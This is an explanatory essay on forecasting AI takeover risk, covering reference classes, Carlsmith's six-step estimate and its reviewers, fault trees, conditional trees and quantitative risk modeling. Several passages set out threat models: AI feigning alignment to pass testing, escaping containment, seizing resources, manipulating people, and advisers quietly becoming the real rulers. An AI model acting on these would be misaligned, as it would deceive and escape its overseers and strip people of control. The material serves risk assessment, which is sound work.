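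The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for identifying *superforecasters* (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), thinks that even apparently unique events have useful comparison classes. No country had ever left the euro when Greece seemed about to do so in 2015. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes Tetlock's point that a Greek exit would still have been a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency. He says much the same of the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union. The superforecaster Robert de Neufville concedes that a comparison becomes less useful as the likeness weakens, but prefers a weak comparison to none. A nuclear war, for example, would differ from a conventional war in important ways but would probably escalate similarly.

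### Mammoths, recalled cars and asteroids

Freitas-Groff's 2023 study *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* sorts dozens of comparisons for superhuman AGI into six classes. It measures up to two things in each class: how often something like human extinction followed, and what share of the available resources the newcomer came to control.

The class with the most weight is species that met a much more capable one. People often argue that AI could do to us what we did to other animals. About half the species of megafauna (very large animals) died out in the millennia after humans reached them, as did 67% of the genera, the broader groups to which species belong. But humans are only one intelligent species. There are eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff found no sign that the other seven had wiped anything out, so the average for a great ape is 50% divided by eight, or about 6%. Dividing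 by all 450 or so primate species gives 0.11%. The estimate therefore ranges from 50% down to about 0.1%, depending on which animals count as intelligent newcomers. Another comparison is with mammals that people brought to islands. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new herbivores didn't raise it at all.

Humans took thousands of years to do this damage, so the study also has to convert human time into AI time. Freitas-Groff gives equal weight to two possibilities. In one, the AI works no faster than a biological species and would achieve roughly nothing in fifty years. In the other, its speed depends on how much computation it performs, and it would do all the damage within that time. This weighting alone halves most of the figures.

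Another class is alleged threats to human survival whose risk someone has estimated at least partly from data, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons. The highest estimate is for bioterrorism, at about 0.06% over fifty years, and it depends on an assumption about how the size of attacks varies. Freitas-Groff thinks these figures probably understate the risk from AI, because an AI, unlike an asteroid, might pursue survivors. But the class excludes threats that nobody has managed to estimate from data, including AI.

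Inventions seem the most natural reference class, since AI is an invention. Freitas-Groff selected historic inventions that could have inspired a plausible story about extinction and applied the Jeffreys formula for records in which the event never occurred. Counting inventions individually gives about 80 of them and a 0.6% risk of extinction from the next one. Grouping them into distinct categories gives about nine and a risk of 5%. Neither list contains an extinction, so the eightfold difference comes entirely from the grouping. Oddly, the formula also gives a lower risk for the next invention when the list of frightening past inventions is longer.

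The remaining classes are weaker, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges. One class, product defects, includes three very different rates. Manufacturers recalled 58.5% of car models within fifty years of production, drug companies withdrew 1.35% of new medicines over safety, and the estimated chance of dying from recalled meat is about 2 in 10 billion. It's hard to say which kind of defect corresponds to the end of humanity. For existing AI systems, the study fits curves to the few deaths in a database of AI incidents and extends them to eight billion deaths. Some curves give a risk of zero and one gives 1 in 10,000 a year, but none passes a test of fit to the data. The last class, states and companies, includes no extinctions and provides figures only for control of resources.

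| Class | Risk of extinction over fifty years, arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable one | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Alleged extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Existing AI systems | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.03% |

### How the averaging produces the answer

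Freitas-Groff concludes that the comparisons support between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 6 chance of extinction from AGI by 2070. Averages based on the same evidence differ by a factor of more than 100, from about 0.03% to 4%.

The geometric average used here multiplies the n odds together and takes the nth root, which gives very low estimates much more influence than they have in an arithmetic average. The 50% for megafauna and the 0.11% that comes from dividing it among all primates have an arithmetic average of 25% and a geometric average of about 3%. If you think one of the two comparisons is right but don't know which, the arithmetic average is correct, because the probabilities of rival hypotheses combine that way. The geometric average makes more sense if both are noisy measurements of the same quantity. Reference classes seem more like rival hypotheses, which favours the arithmetic average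 of 3.75%. But when estimates are this uneven, their arithmetic average depends almost entirely on the highest ones, so anyone who adopts it is relying mainly on the megafauna.

The weights matter as much. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class and the next most to the alleged threats, largely by intuition, and invites readers to try other weights. If only these two classes counted and had equal weight, the arithmetic average would be 3.3%. Giving the threats nine-tenths of the weight would reduce it to 0.7%. The data don't determine the weights, so two people can agree on every count in the study and still reach estimates that differ fivefold.

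The study also contains more ordinary mistakes. Its fifty-year average for species is 6.7% in the summary and 8.2% in the detailed section, and several of the published averages lie outside the ranges they summarise, which is impossible for an average. The study covers the first fifty years after superhuman AGI arrives, so the date "by 2070" is right only if AGI had arrived at about the time of writing. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and non-academic, and none of these mistakes changes the general picture, but they are a reason not to quote its results to two decimal places.

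The figures for control are higher. Freitas-Groff estimates that AGI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources that people would otherwise have, with averages of about 16% and 26%. These figures also depend on the measure used. Humans use half of the world's land, but humans and their livestock make up only 4% of animal life by weight. American governments spend the equivalent of 44% of GDP, companies hold more than half of the world's assets, and 99.9% of people are citizens of a state.

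The 5% to 60% is mostly a share of resources, not the probability of an AI takeover. An AI that ran a quarter of the economy on its owners' instructions would count towards that share. People hand resources to governments partly because they want roads and courts, and in a democracy they can dismiss the people in charge. The averages also mix these shares with the probability that a major invention transforms the world, which Freitas-Groff admits is quite another way of thinking about control. The study gives some reason to expect AI to become very powerful, but that could happen with people still in charge.

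Freitas-Groff concludes that an extinction risk in the single digits or low double digits is consistent with the comparisons, so nobody needs exotic reasoning to take it seriously. Freitas-Groff also concludes that a risk well above that requires a very selective choice of classes, since only the comparison with the megafauna gives such a high figure. The second conclusion is firmer. A pessimist may have good reasons to think that the megafauna are the right comparison, but has to defend that choice.

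### What plagues, wars and rats have in common

In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Jacob Steinhardt, who studies AI at Berkeley, instead looks at what has killed large numbers of people or wiped out species, and identifies the properties those causes share. A new technology deserves more worry if it has the same properties, however it is classified.

For human deaths, Steinhardt combined lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. Seventeen events in the lists killed at least 1% of the people alive within a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven have happened since 1500, which implies a chance of about 2% a year. Events ten times as deadly seem to be a tenth as common, so the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity would be 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

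That 0.2% comes from extending a curve. No event on the list has killed a tenth of humanity since 1500, and only two did before then, the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth. Two in two thousand years would be 0.1% a year, although old records surely miss some events. Either figure is a sounder base rate than any available for AI takeover, because it is at least based on the kind of event it estimates. But both figures cover mass death from all causes, and a takeover could happen without killing anyone.

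None of the seventeen catastrophes was the direct result of a new technology. Steinhardt infers that being a new technology is not enough to put AI far above the base rate, and looks for more specific properties. The causes of the past catastrophes either started on a huge scale, as droughts and volcanic eruptions do, or could grow to one. Germs and invasive species reached that scale by copying themselves among victims that had not adapted to them, and armies reached it by coordinating large numbers of people who wanted land or power. AI systems can copy themselves and adapt quickly to new data, and developers could train them to coordinate in larger groups than people can.

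The work on extinct animals explains why such properties are usually not enough. Most predators don't exterminate their prey, because the prey evolve defences and a predator that eats nearly all its prey starves. Similarly, a germ that kills nearly all its hosts has few left to infect. A killer generally drives its victims extinct only if they lack defences and it can survive without them. Rats on an island could eat other food when few nesting birds were left, and human hunters could live on small game and plants as the mammoths dwindled.

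This is more informative about AI than the list of properties. An AI that needs people to run power stations and build computer chips would destroy itself by destroying us, like a predator that wipes out its only prey. The danger of human extinction would rise sharply once machines could maintain themselves. An AI's dependence on people offers less protection against takeover, because rulers can control people they depend on.

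Steinhardt also shows that extinction rates depended heavily on how much warning animals had. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, Africa south of the Sahara lost 5% of its larger mammal species, while Australia and its neighbouring islands lost 67%. African animals had evolved alongside humans, but Australian ones met skilled hunters suddenly. Freitas-Groff reports the same pattern and compares it to the worry that AI abilities might jump too fast for people to adapt. Climate change also contributed to the extinctions, particularly in Eurasia, which confounds the comparison. It is still better evidence than the average over all animals, because the newcomers were humans in every region and the main difference was how familiar the animals were with them.

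Steinhardt's analysis can't show how often things with these dangerous properties cause catastrophes, because it counts only the catastrophes. Estimating that rate would require counting all the new germs, invasive species and ambitious armies, including the great majority that never came near killing 1% of humanity. Computer viruses also copy themselves and spread worldwide, but they have not caused such a catastrophe. Steinhardt expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% risk of a very deadly catastrophe over 25 years, but this is a personal judgement and not a result of the count.

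### Cortés and his allies

Some historical cases look more literally like takeovers. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, is about three men who conquered large territories with very small forces. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later he had taken the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro invaded the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized enough ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 to dominate its trade for Portugal, usually with about a thousand Europeans.

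Kokotajlo argued against a simple model of conquest, in which an AI that starts in one laboratory would need godlike technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He thinks the conquistadors' steel, horses and slow, primitive guns gave them a real but limited advantage. They also had experience dealing with strangers, which let them judge whom to befriend, whom to deceive and when to take an emperor hostage. An AI might need only a similar advantage over its opponents, perhaps without any new weapons.

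Comparing 500 men with several million is misleading, though, because the 500 had local allies. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from Tlaxcala and other places that resented Aztec rule. The defenders numbered between 80,000 and 300,000, so the two armies may have been about the same size, and roughly one attacker in a hundred was Spanish. The Tlaxcalans were fighting their own war against an old enemy and could hardly have known that the Spaniards would later break their treaties and rule over everyone.

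Kokotajlo makes this the central argument of *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk given the same year. Conquest is a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to be stronger than everyone at once. With AI, the war might be between people with AI advisers and people without them, rather than between people and robots, and the advisers on the winning side might gradually become the real rulers. This is more plausible than a lone machine defeating the world's armies. It also leaves people a defence they wouldn't have against a lone machine, because they can refuse the alliance, although the Tlaxcalans chose to ally with Cortés.

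Disease is the other complication. Matthew Barnett objected in the comments on the essay that smallpox was the main reason the Spaniards won, since it killed between 60% and 90% of the Inca population within a few years and ruined the Aztec chain of command. Before Pizarro arrived, it had also killed the Inca emperor and his heir, which started the civil war that Pizarro exploited. If so, the lesson would be about pandemics and have little to do with cunning or modest advantages in technology. Kokotajlo replied that even a loss of 90% would only have reduced the odds against the Spaniards from about 10,000:1 to 1,000:1. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people loses far more than nine-tenths of its strength, because too few people are left to give orders or grow food.

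The timing of the smallpox epidemic in Mexico partly supports both sides. Cortés had captured the emperor and won important allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs, so the epidemic can't explain those successes. But the Aztecs had also driven the Spaniards out of the capital with heavy losses before the epidemic, and Cortés took the city only after it. In Peru the disease arrived before the Spaniards and created an opening for them. Afonso is Kokotajlo's best evidence that neither plague nor civil war was necessary, since he had help from neither. However, he captured ports and did not topple the region's great empires. Kokotajlo first added a caveat about "times of chaos and disruption" and withdrew it after reading three long histories, but it seems right for Mexico and Peru.

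None of this shows how often attempts at conquest succeed. Kokotajlo denies cherry-picking and says he more or less predicted Afonso's case. Having thought of Cortés and Pizarro, he expected to find a third example from the same time and place, and a quick search led him to Afonso. This is a fair point, but a search for famous conquerors will mostly find people who succeeded. When someone asked about failed expeditions after the talk, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and starved, but he did not know the figure for the rest of the world. Another reader asked why no empire had ever covered the whole world if every conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that large empires suffer from slow communication and weak loyalty at the edges. AI systems might suffer less from slow communication, but the history of conquest cannot confirm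 that.

Any one of the three conquests is enough to refute the claim that a small force with moderate advantages could never take control of a much larger society. But they don't show how often this happens. The comparison with AI is also limited because nobody built Cortés or could switch him off.

### Reference class tennis

With so many comparisons available, each side of a dispute can keep answering the other's with its own. Yudkowsky, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), calls this "reference class tennis". One writer had dismissed the idea of an AI-driven upheaval by classing it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly failed every time. The economist Robin Hanson classed it instead with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which was followed by much faster growth, and predicted that the next change would bring an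 economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky would have chosen the origin of life and the beginning of human design, a comparison that suggests people who expect the future to resemble the past will look foolish.

Yudkowsky objects mainly to using a reference class to end the argument. Forecasters take the *outside view* when they rely on how similar cases turned out instead of on the details of the present one. The method has good support from experiments on planning. Students who expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline actually finished one day before it, and they could have predicted this by asking themselves when they had finished the last one. The outside view works for homework because there are many past cases, and the next essay is as similar to them as they are to one another. Yudkowsky compares it to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many drawn.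 He argues that self-improving AI and the invention of farming are not similar in this way, so the method's success with essays is no reason to ignore arguments about how AI works.

Hanson protested in the comments that he had discussed those arguments at length and had never tried to stop the conversation. He thought the useful question was how well grounded each side's concepts were, and he doubted that "intelligence" and "self-improving" had much of a record. A broad reference class is not enough reason to dismiss a detailed argument, but people who make detailed arguments about unfamiliar things also have a poor record, so Hanson is entitled to ask for evidence that this argument is better. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 mailing list exchange, one participant proposed a class for this situation. It would contain past events that somebody had predicted while insisting that nothing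 else was like them, and one could count how many happened. The reply was that if the class isn't immediately obvious, you can't make one up and call the result an outside view.

Kokotajlo, in *Taboo "Outside View"*, similarly complains that people use the good reputation of reference class forecasting to support much looser methods. His criticism applies to most of the comparisons here, including the conquistadors. Tetlock's Greek example is much closer to the homework case. Governments often fail to reach agreements, for reasons that also applied in 2015, but nobody has a set of past cases in which people built something more capable than themselves.

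Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think that Tetlock's defence does not extend to AI takeover. They list classes that people have tried, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that cause mass deaths, and argue that none of them is evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether developers will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. They allow that history can offer qualitative insights, but not numbers that would justify a policy. Freitas-Groff gives the best available reply, that some classes are still more plausible than others and that laying them out at least shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on.

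Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the overall probability. The five classes with figures for extinction have averages that differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so a forecaster has to choose among them by judging how AI will behave, which is what the classes were supposed to help with. But they go too far in saying that the classes provide no evidence about losing control. The animal extinctions are evidence of what happens when a more capable species arrives that has no particular regard for the others, and the difference between Africa and Australia suggests that how quickly it arrives matters a good deal. However, people design AI systems, and can test them before release and keep a way to shut them down, while the megafauna had no such control over humans. The extinctions can therefore help to estimate only what would happen to people if an indifferent and more capable AI had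 already escaped their control, and estimating the chance of such an escape requires separate evidence.

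## How is a takeover broken into steps that can be estimated?

Many forecasters estimate the risk of an AI takeover by listing what would have to happen first, giving each step a probability and combining the probabilities. They call this *decomposition*. People may judge the steps better than the whole, and a critic who disagrees with the estimate can say which step they think is wrong.

To combine the parts, forecasters use the *chain rule*. The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given that the first has happened:

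P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose one flight in five leaves late, and the same storm can delay several flights. If a second flight leaves late 60% of the time when the first one does, the chance that both leave late is 20% × 60%, or 12%. Multiplying 20% by 20% would give only 4%, because it treats the two delays as unrelated. In a longer chain, each new probability likewise assumes that everything earlier in the chain has happened. Forecasters who lose track of those assumptions, or who overlook another route to the same outcome, can get a badly wrong total.

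### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, applied the chain rule to AI takeover by estimating the probability that six things would all happen by 2070.

| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Probability of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are very capable, make plans and understand the uses of power | 65% | 65% |
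| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some flawed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
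| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first five steps together amount to an AI takeover, with an estimated probability of 5.4%. The sixth step is that the takeover is also an existential catastrophe, and including it lowers the estimate to the 5% that Carlsmith published.

The systems in step 1 outperform the best people at some kind of work that brings power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They also plan, using a model of the world good enough to predict what would happen if they had more computers or if someone tried to switch them off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans, but its model covers only the board. Carlsmith based his 65% on his colleagues' forecasts, surveys of experts and the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users then expected the first AGI in about 2038. He thought a figure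 below 10% was "weirdly confident".

He gave 80% to step 2 because much of the work people want from AI seems to need planning and an understanding of the wider world. These abilities might also emerge in training even if nobody wanted them. He left 20% for the possibility that collections of specialised programs could do the same work without them.

Carlsmith found step 3 the hardest to judge, and gave it a probability of 40%. Developers select AI systems for how well they perform on tests, and do not directly choose or understand the goals behind the performance. He therefore expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would be safe in every possible situation. But a system only has to be safe in the situations it will meet. Developers might come close to this by training hard against any power-seeking they can see, and ordinary testing should expose many failures before release.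 A flawed system would have to get past this training and testing, perhaps by pretending to be aligned, or by being so profitable that a company released it despite its doubts.

The $1 trillion of damage in step 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thought damage on this scale was more likely than not if the first three steps happened, because companies would then have good reasons to use AI and could build flawed systems more easily than safe ones. He gave a 35% chance that the damage would stay below this level, because people might learn enough from smaller accidents or the flawed systems might be too limited to do so much harm.

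An AI that seeks power may still fail to get it, in which case step 5 would not happen. It would need computers, money, and people or robots to act for it, and it would have to hide its activities or withstand the response. Its opponents might have AI systems of their own. People have also held back from technologies before, such as human cloning, and a frightening accident could lead to international restrictions that seem out of the question today. But AI might advance too fast for people to learn from accidents, and anyone who slowed down might lose out to competitors. Carlsmith gave step 5 a 40% chance because he thought a world that had already suffered such damage would be in a dire position.

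Carlsmith admitted he had thought little about step 6. A takeover might not be a catastrophe if the AI systems went on to create a good future, and some people expect any sufficiently intelligent being to arrive at good goals. Carlsmith doubted that intelligence leads to good goals. He pointed out that a program built to lose at chess will not adopt winning as its goal as it becomes more intelligent.

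He didn't trust the total very much. Pessimistic and optimistic values for the steps gave totals from 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also thought 5% was slightly too low, because a takeover could skip a step. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. In an appendix he compressed the argument into three steps with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. That is lower than the longer version's 5.1%, though it should be at least as high because the shorter version includes takeovers without strong incentives. The inconsistency is small compared with the uncertainty in any single step.

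In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. He left the six published figures unchanged, so readers cannot tell from the note which step he changed his mind about.

### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the argument and give their own probabilities. In the twelve reviews it published, the probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The table shows five of these estimates alongside those of Carlsmith and a group of superforecasters.

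| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| David Wallace, philosopher | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
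| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 medians | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Thorstad and Kokotajlo almost agreed about when capable AI would arrive and how bad a takeover would be. Their estimates differed by a factor of 750 on step 3 and 190 on step 5. Thorstad saw little argument that AI systems would tend to seek power, and doubted that people would permanently lose power. Kokotajlo expected few useful warnings and a poor response to them. Anyone trying to settle their dispute could therefore look for evidence on those two steps rather than on when capable AI will arrive.

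Wallace and the engineer both arrived at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought such systems probably wouldn't exist by 2070, but that if they did and were flawed, they would very likely do great damage. The engineer expected them to exist but trusted people to learn from early accidents. In a survey that collected only final estimates, the two would have appeared to agree.

Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six steps multiply to 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%. He was one of the reviewers who worried that a long list of steps pushes estimates down.

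The superforecasters came from Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. Twenty-one of them reviewed the argument separately in September 2022, and their median for the whole chain was 0.3%. They then discussed it, others joined in, and by May 2023 the group's median was 1%. They were more confident than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less confident about the rest. Their medians for the six steps multiply to only 0.2%, which is possible because the median of a group's totals need not equal the product of its medians. But some individuals' own estimates were inconsistent. One gave six figures that multiply to 0.4% and an overall estimate of 15%.

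Part of the disagreement is about values rather than forecasting. The group gave only 40% to step 6, which depends heavily on what makes a future good. Without that step, their medians imply about a 0.5% chance of takeover, still a tenth of Carlsmith's 5.4%.

### The early steps in 2026

The capabilities that seemed decades away to some reviewers have arrived much sooner. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists social engineering, finding software vulnerabilities and carrying out complex plans autonomously among the abilities that language models have rapidly gained. People can still argue about whether any system fully meets Carlsmith's standard, which requires it to beat the best humans and almost completely automate the work. But 65% now looks low for a step that has another 44 years to happen. The incentives in step 2 are also clear, since AI companies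 compete to sell agents that plan and act by themselves.

If we set both steps to 100% and leave the others unchanged, Carlsmith's original estimate rises from 5.1% to 9.9%. Wallace's rises from 2% to 21%, while the engineer's rises only from 2% to 5%. So Wallace and the engineer, who gave the same overall estimate, should revise it by very different amounts after the same news.

These are illustrations, not updated forecasts, because the early arrival of capable AI also affects the later steps. On step 3, Carlsmith was somewhat reassured that fifty years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If the systems arrive in a few years, developers will have had much less time, although they will also have had real systems to test. Wallace suspected that people would have to understand an AI's goals to build such a capable system at all, so if developers have managed without that understanding,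 his 30% for step 3 may be too low. The incidents of 2026 are relevant to steps 3 and 4, but step 4 requires $1 trillion of damage. The 2021–22 figures are now more useful for showing where people disagree than for estimating the risk.

### Fault trees

A takeover could happen in several ways, and a single chain of steps can't show alternatives. Engineers show them with a *fault tree*, a method made prominent by a 1975 study of nuclear reactors. They put the failure they fear at the top and work down to its possible causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also discusses *event trees*, which start from an initial fault and branch forwards into its possible consequences.

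In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. They gave no probabilities because they thought many were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The smaller tree below is based on theirs and uses invented figures to show the arithmetic.

```
AI TAKEOVER (3.2%)
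 AND
 |-- An AI becomes able to take control (9.9%)
 |    AND
 |    |-- Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence (90%)
 |    |-- Someone builds an AI able to start it (55%)
 |    |    OR
 |    |    |-- using a new design (50%)
 |    |    |-- by copying a human brain (10%)
 |    |-- Containment fails (20%)
 |         AND
 |         |-- Limits on self-improvement fail (50%)
 |         |-- Restrictions on the resulting AI fail (40%)
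 |              OR
 |              |-- nobody imposes any (20%)
 |              |-- the AI escapes them (25%)
 |-- It uses that ability against human wishes (32.4%)
      AND
      |-- People fail to make its goals safe (40%)
      |-- It does not make its own goals safe (90%)
      |-- Nothing deters it (90%)
```

We multiply the probabilities at an AND gate, as in the chain rule. At an OR gate, we work out the chance that none of the causes occurs and subtract it from 1. For the two ways of building the AI, that gives 1 − (0.5 × 0.9), or 55%. This calculation assumes that the causes are independent. So does the rest of the tree, unless each probability already takes the others into account.

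Choosing the wrong gate can change the estimate more than entering a wrong probability. Barrett and Baum describe the gate under "containment fails" as an OR in one sentence, so that containment fails if either safeguard does, and as an AND in the next, so that both must fail. The AND must be right, because the later restrictions could still hold an AI that gets past the limits on self-improvement. An OR would raise the chance that containment fails from 20% to 70%, and the chance of takeover from 3.2% to 11.2%.

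Barrett and Baum marked the gates for measures that might give an AI safe goals "AND/OR?", because it was unclear whether one good measure would be enough or several would have to work together. Engineers can usually settle that question for a power station by checking how the pumps are connected.

Forecasters can also use the tree to see where safety work would reduce the risk most. If researchers made the restrictions impossible to escape, the risk would fall by half, to 1.6%. Preventing anyone from copying a human brain would lower it only to 2.9%, because the other route to a self-improving AI would remain open. Barrett and Baum attach possible interventions to their tree for this purpose, including AI systems that keep other AI systems in check and boards that review risky research.

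Barrett and Baum's tree covers a narrower danger than Carlsmith's chain, which requires neither rapid self-improvement nor a single dominant AI. They also assume, without endorsing the assumption, that losing control to an AI is not in itself a catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith puts the probability that it is at 95%. Their original tree therefore estimates the chance that a superintelligent AI with the upper hand does something disastrous, and would not count a takeover by a benevolent one.

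A deeper problem is that engineers draw fault trees for machines assembled from parts they can test separately, such as valves. Touzet and colleagues point out that current AI systems come from a training process that adjusts billions of numbers at once, so developers have no blueprint that explains how a system works. The boxes in a fault tree for AI takeover are broad descriptions of what might go wrong, and nobody can test one by itself to measure how often it happens.

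### Which early events would change people's minds?

Forecasters can also look for events that would indicate a catastrophe had become more or less likely, even if those events were not necessary steps towards one. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for finding such events. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the population below 5,000, and then named events that would substantially change that estimate. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, although the forecaster could assume that an earlier event in the tree had already happened.

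The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and how likely extinction would be if it did or didn't happen. These figures have to fit together:

P(extinction) = P(event) × P(extinction given event) + P(no event) × P(extinction given no event)

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 2%, and would raise it to 4% if a certain event happened. If that event has a 40% chance, the forecast must fall to about 0.7% if it doesn't happen. Learning whether it happened would move the forecast by 1.6 percentage points on average. A second event would raise the forecast to 50% but has only a one in a thousand chance of happening, so learning whether it happened would move the forecast by about 0.1 points on average. The first event is therefore much more useful to watch for. McCaslin and colleagues used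 a related measure, the *value of information*, and expressed it as a percentage of the maximum possible.

The superforecasters gave the highest score, 6.3%, to a question about whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. A question about what the researchers call administrative disempowerment came second, at 3.6%. This would happen if, for example, by 2030 AI systems in some country kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election or froze the assets of 1% of the population for over a year. Another high-scoring question asked whether developers would have to disable an AI after it had seized resources, manipulated people or broken into important systems, at a cost of more than $5 million. The highest-scoring of the popular AI questions already on forecasting websites scored 0.3%. For questions with answers due by 2030, those from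 the interviews were on average nine times as informative.

All these scores are low, which suggests that the superforecasters did not expect any one answer to change their minds much. The scores are also based on how eight people, in a hurried exercise, predicted they would react to remote events. Nobody can check those predictions until the events do or do not happen. The experts, who on average put the chance of extinction at 17%, appeared to care more about whether developers had aligned AI, while the superforecasters wanted to see concrete harm. The samples are too small to be sure of this difference, but it would make sense, because someone who already believes that a capable, misaligned AI would be lethal has little need to see deaths before becoming more worried.

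McCaslin and colleagues asked about extinction, so their ranking might differ for takeover. Administrative disempowerment, in which machines take away some people's political or economic power without killing anyone, is already a small version of takeover.

### From steps to a quantitative model

Companies and regulators need estimates for particular AI systems, which Carlsmith's chain was never meant to provide. In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, proposed a way to produce them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

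1. Choose a manageable set of scenarios that represent the danger.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose measurements of what an AI system can do, such as its scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how a system with those scores would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of the total risk.

They developed the method on cyberattacks. They listed 560 combinations of attacker, target and method of attack, and kept a small number that were realistic and important. For each one, they estimated how many groups would try, how often each would try in a year, how likely an attempt was to succeed, and how much damage a success would do. Suppose 50 groups each make four attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage. The expected damage is 50 × 4 × 0.05 × $2 million,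 or $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 60, the attempts to six and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $57.6 million. The risk added by AI is the difference, $37.6 million a year.

Experts find it difficult to say how much a particular AI system would help an attacker, so Murray and colleagues show them a task and ask how likely some part of an attack would be to succeed if this were the hardest task the attacker's AI could reliably solve. They repeat the question for increasingly difficult tasks, which lets them estimate the risk from a new system using its test score. The experts give a range for each quantity, discuss their answers and revise them. A computer then picks a value from each range, combines the values, and repeats this many times to show how widely the total could vary. Carlsmith gave a single figure of 5% and described the uncertainty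 around it in words.

The researchers also tested whether their expert reviewers were paying attention. They secretly replaced three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity specialist, along with the reasons for them, and the specialist objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and a subject with many past cases.

How finely to divide a scenario is a matter of judgement. Narrow steps are easier for experts to estimate and more likely to match a test, but a fine breakdown leaves out routes that nobody has listed, which an estimate of a broader step can allow for. Murray and colleagues advise against splitting a step when the choice of parts would introduce more error than it removes. Carlsmith's step 5, which covers everything between a trillion dollars of damage and the end of human power, shows the difficulty. A forecaster could divide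 it into hacking, persuasion, manufacturing and so on, but an AI might succeed by a combination that is not on the list.

### What nobody has solved for loss of control

Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks, but acknowledge that step 3 does not apply to loss of control in the same way. Criminals attacked computers long before they had AI, so analysts can start from a figure based on past attacks and estimate how much AI adds. An AI takeover cannot happen without AI, so the starting figure is zero and experts have to estimate the entire risk without past cases to guide them.

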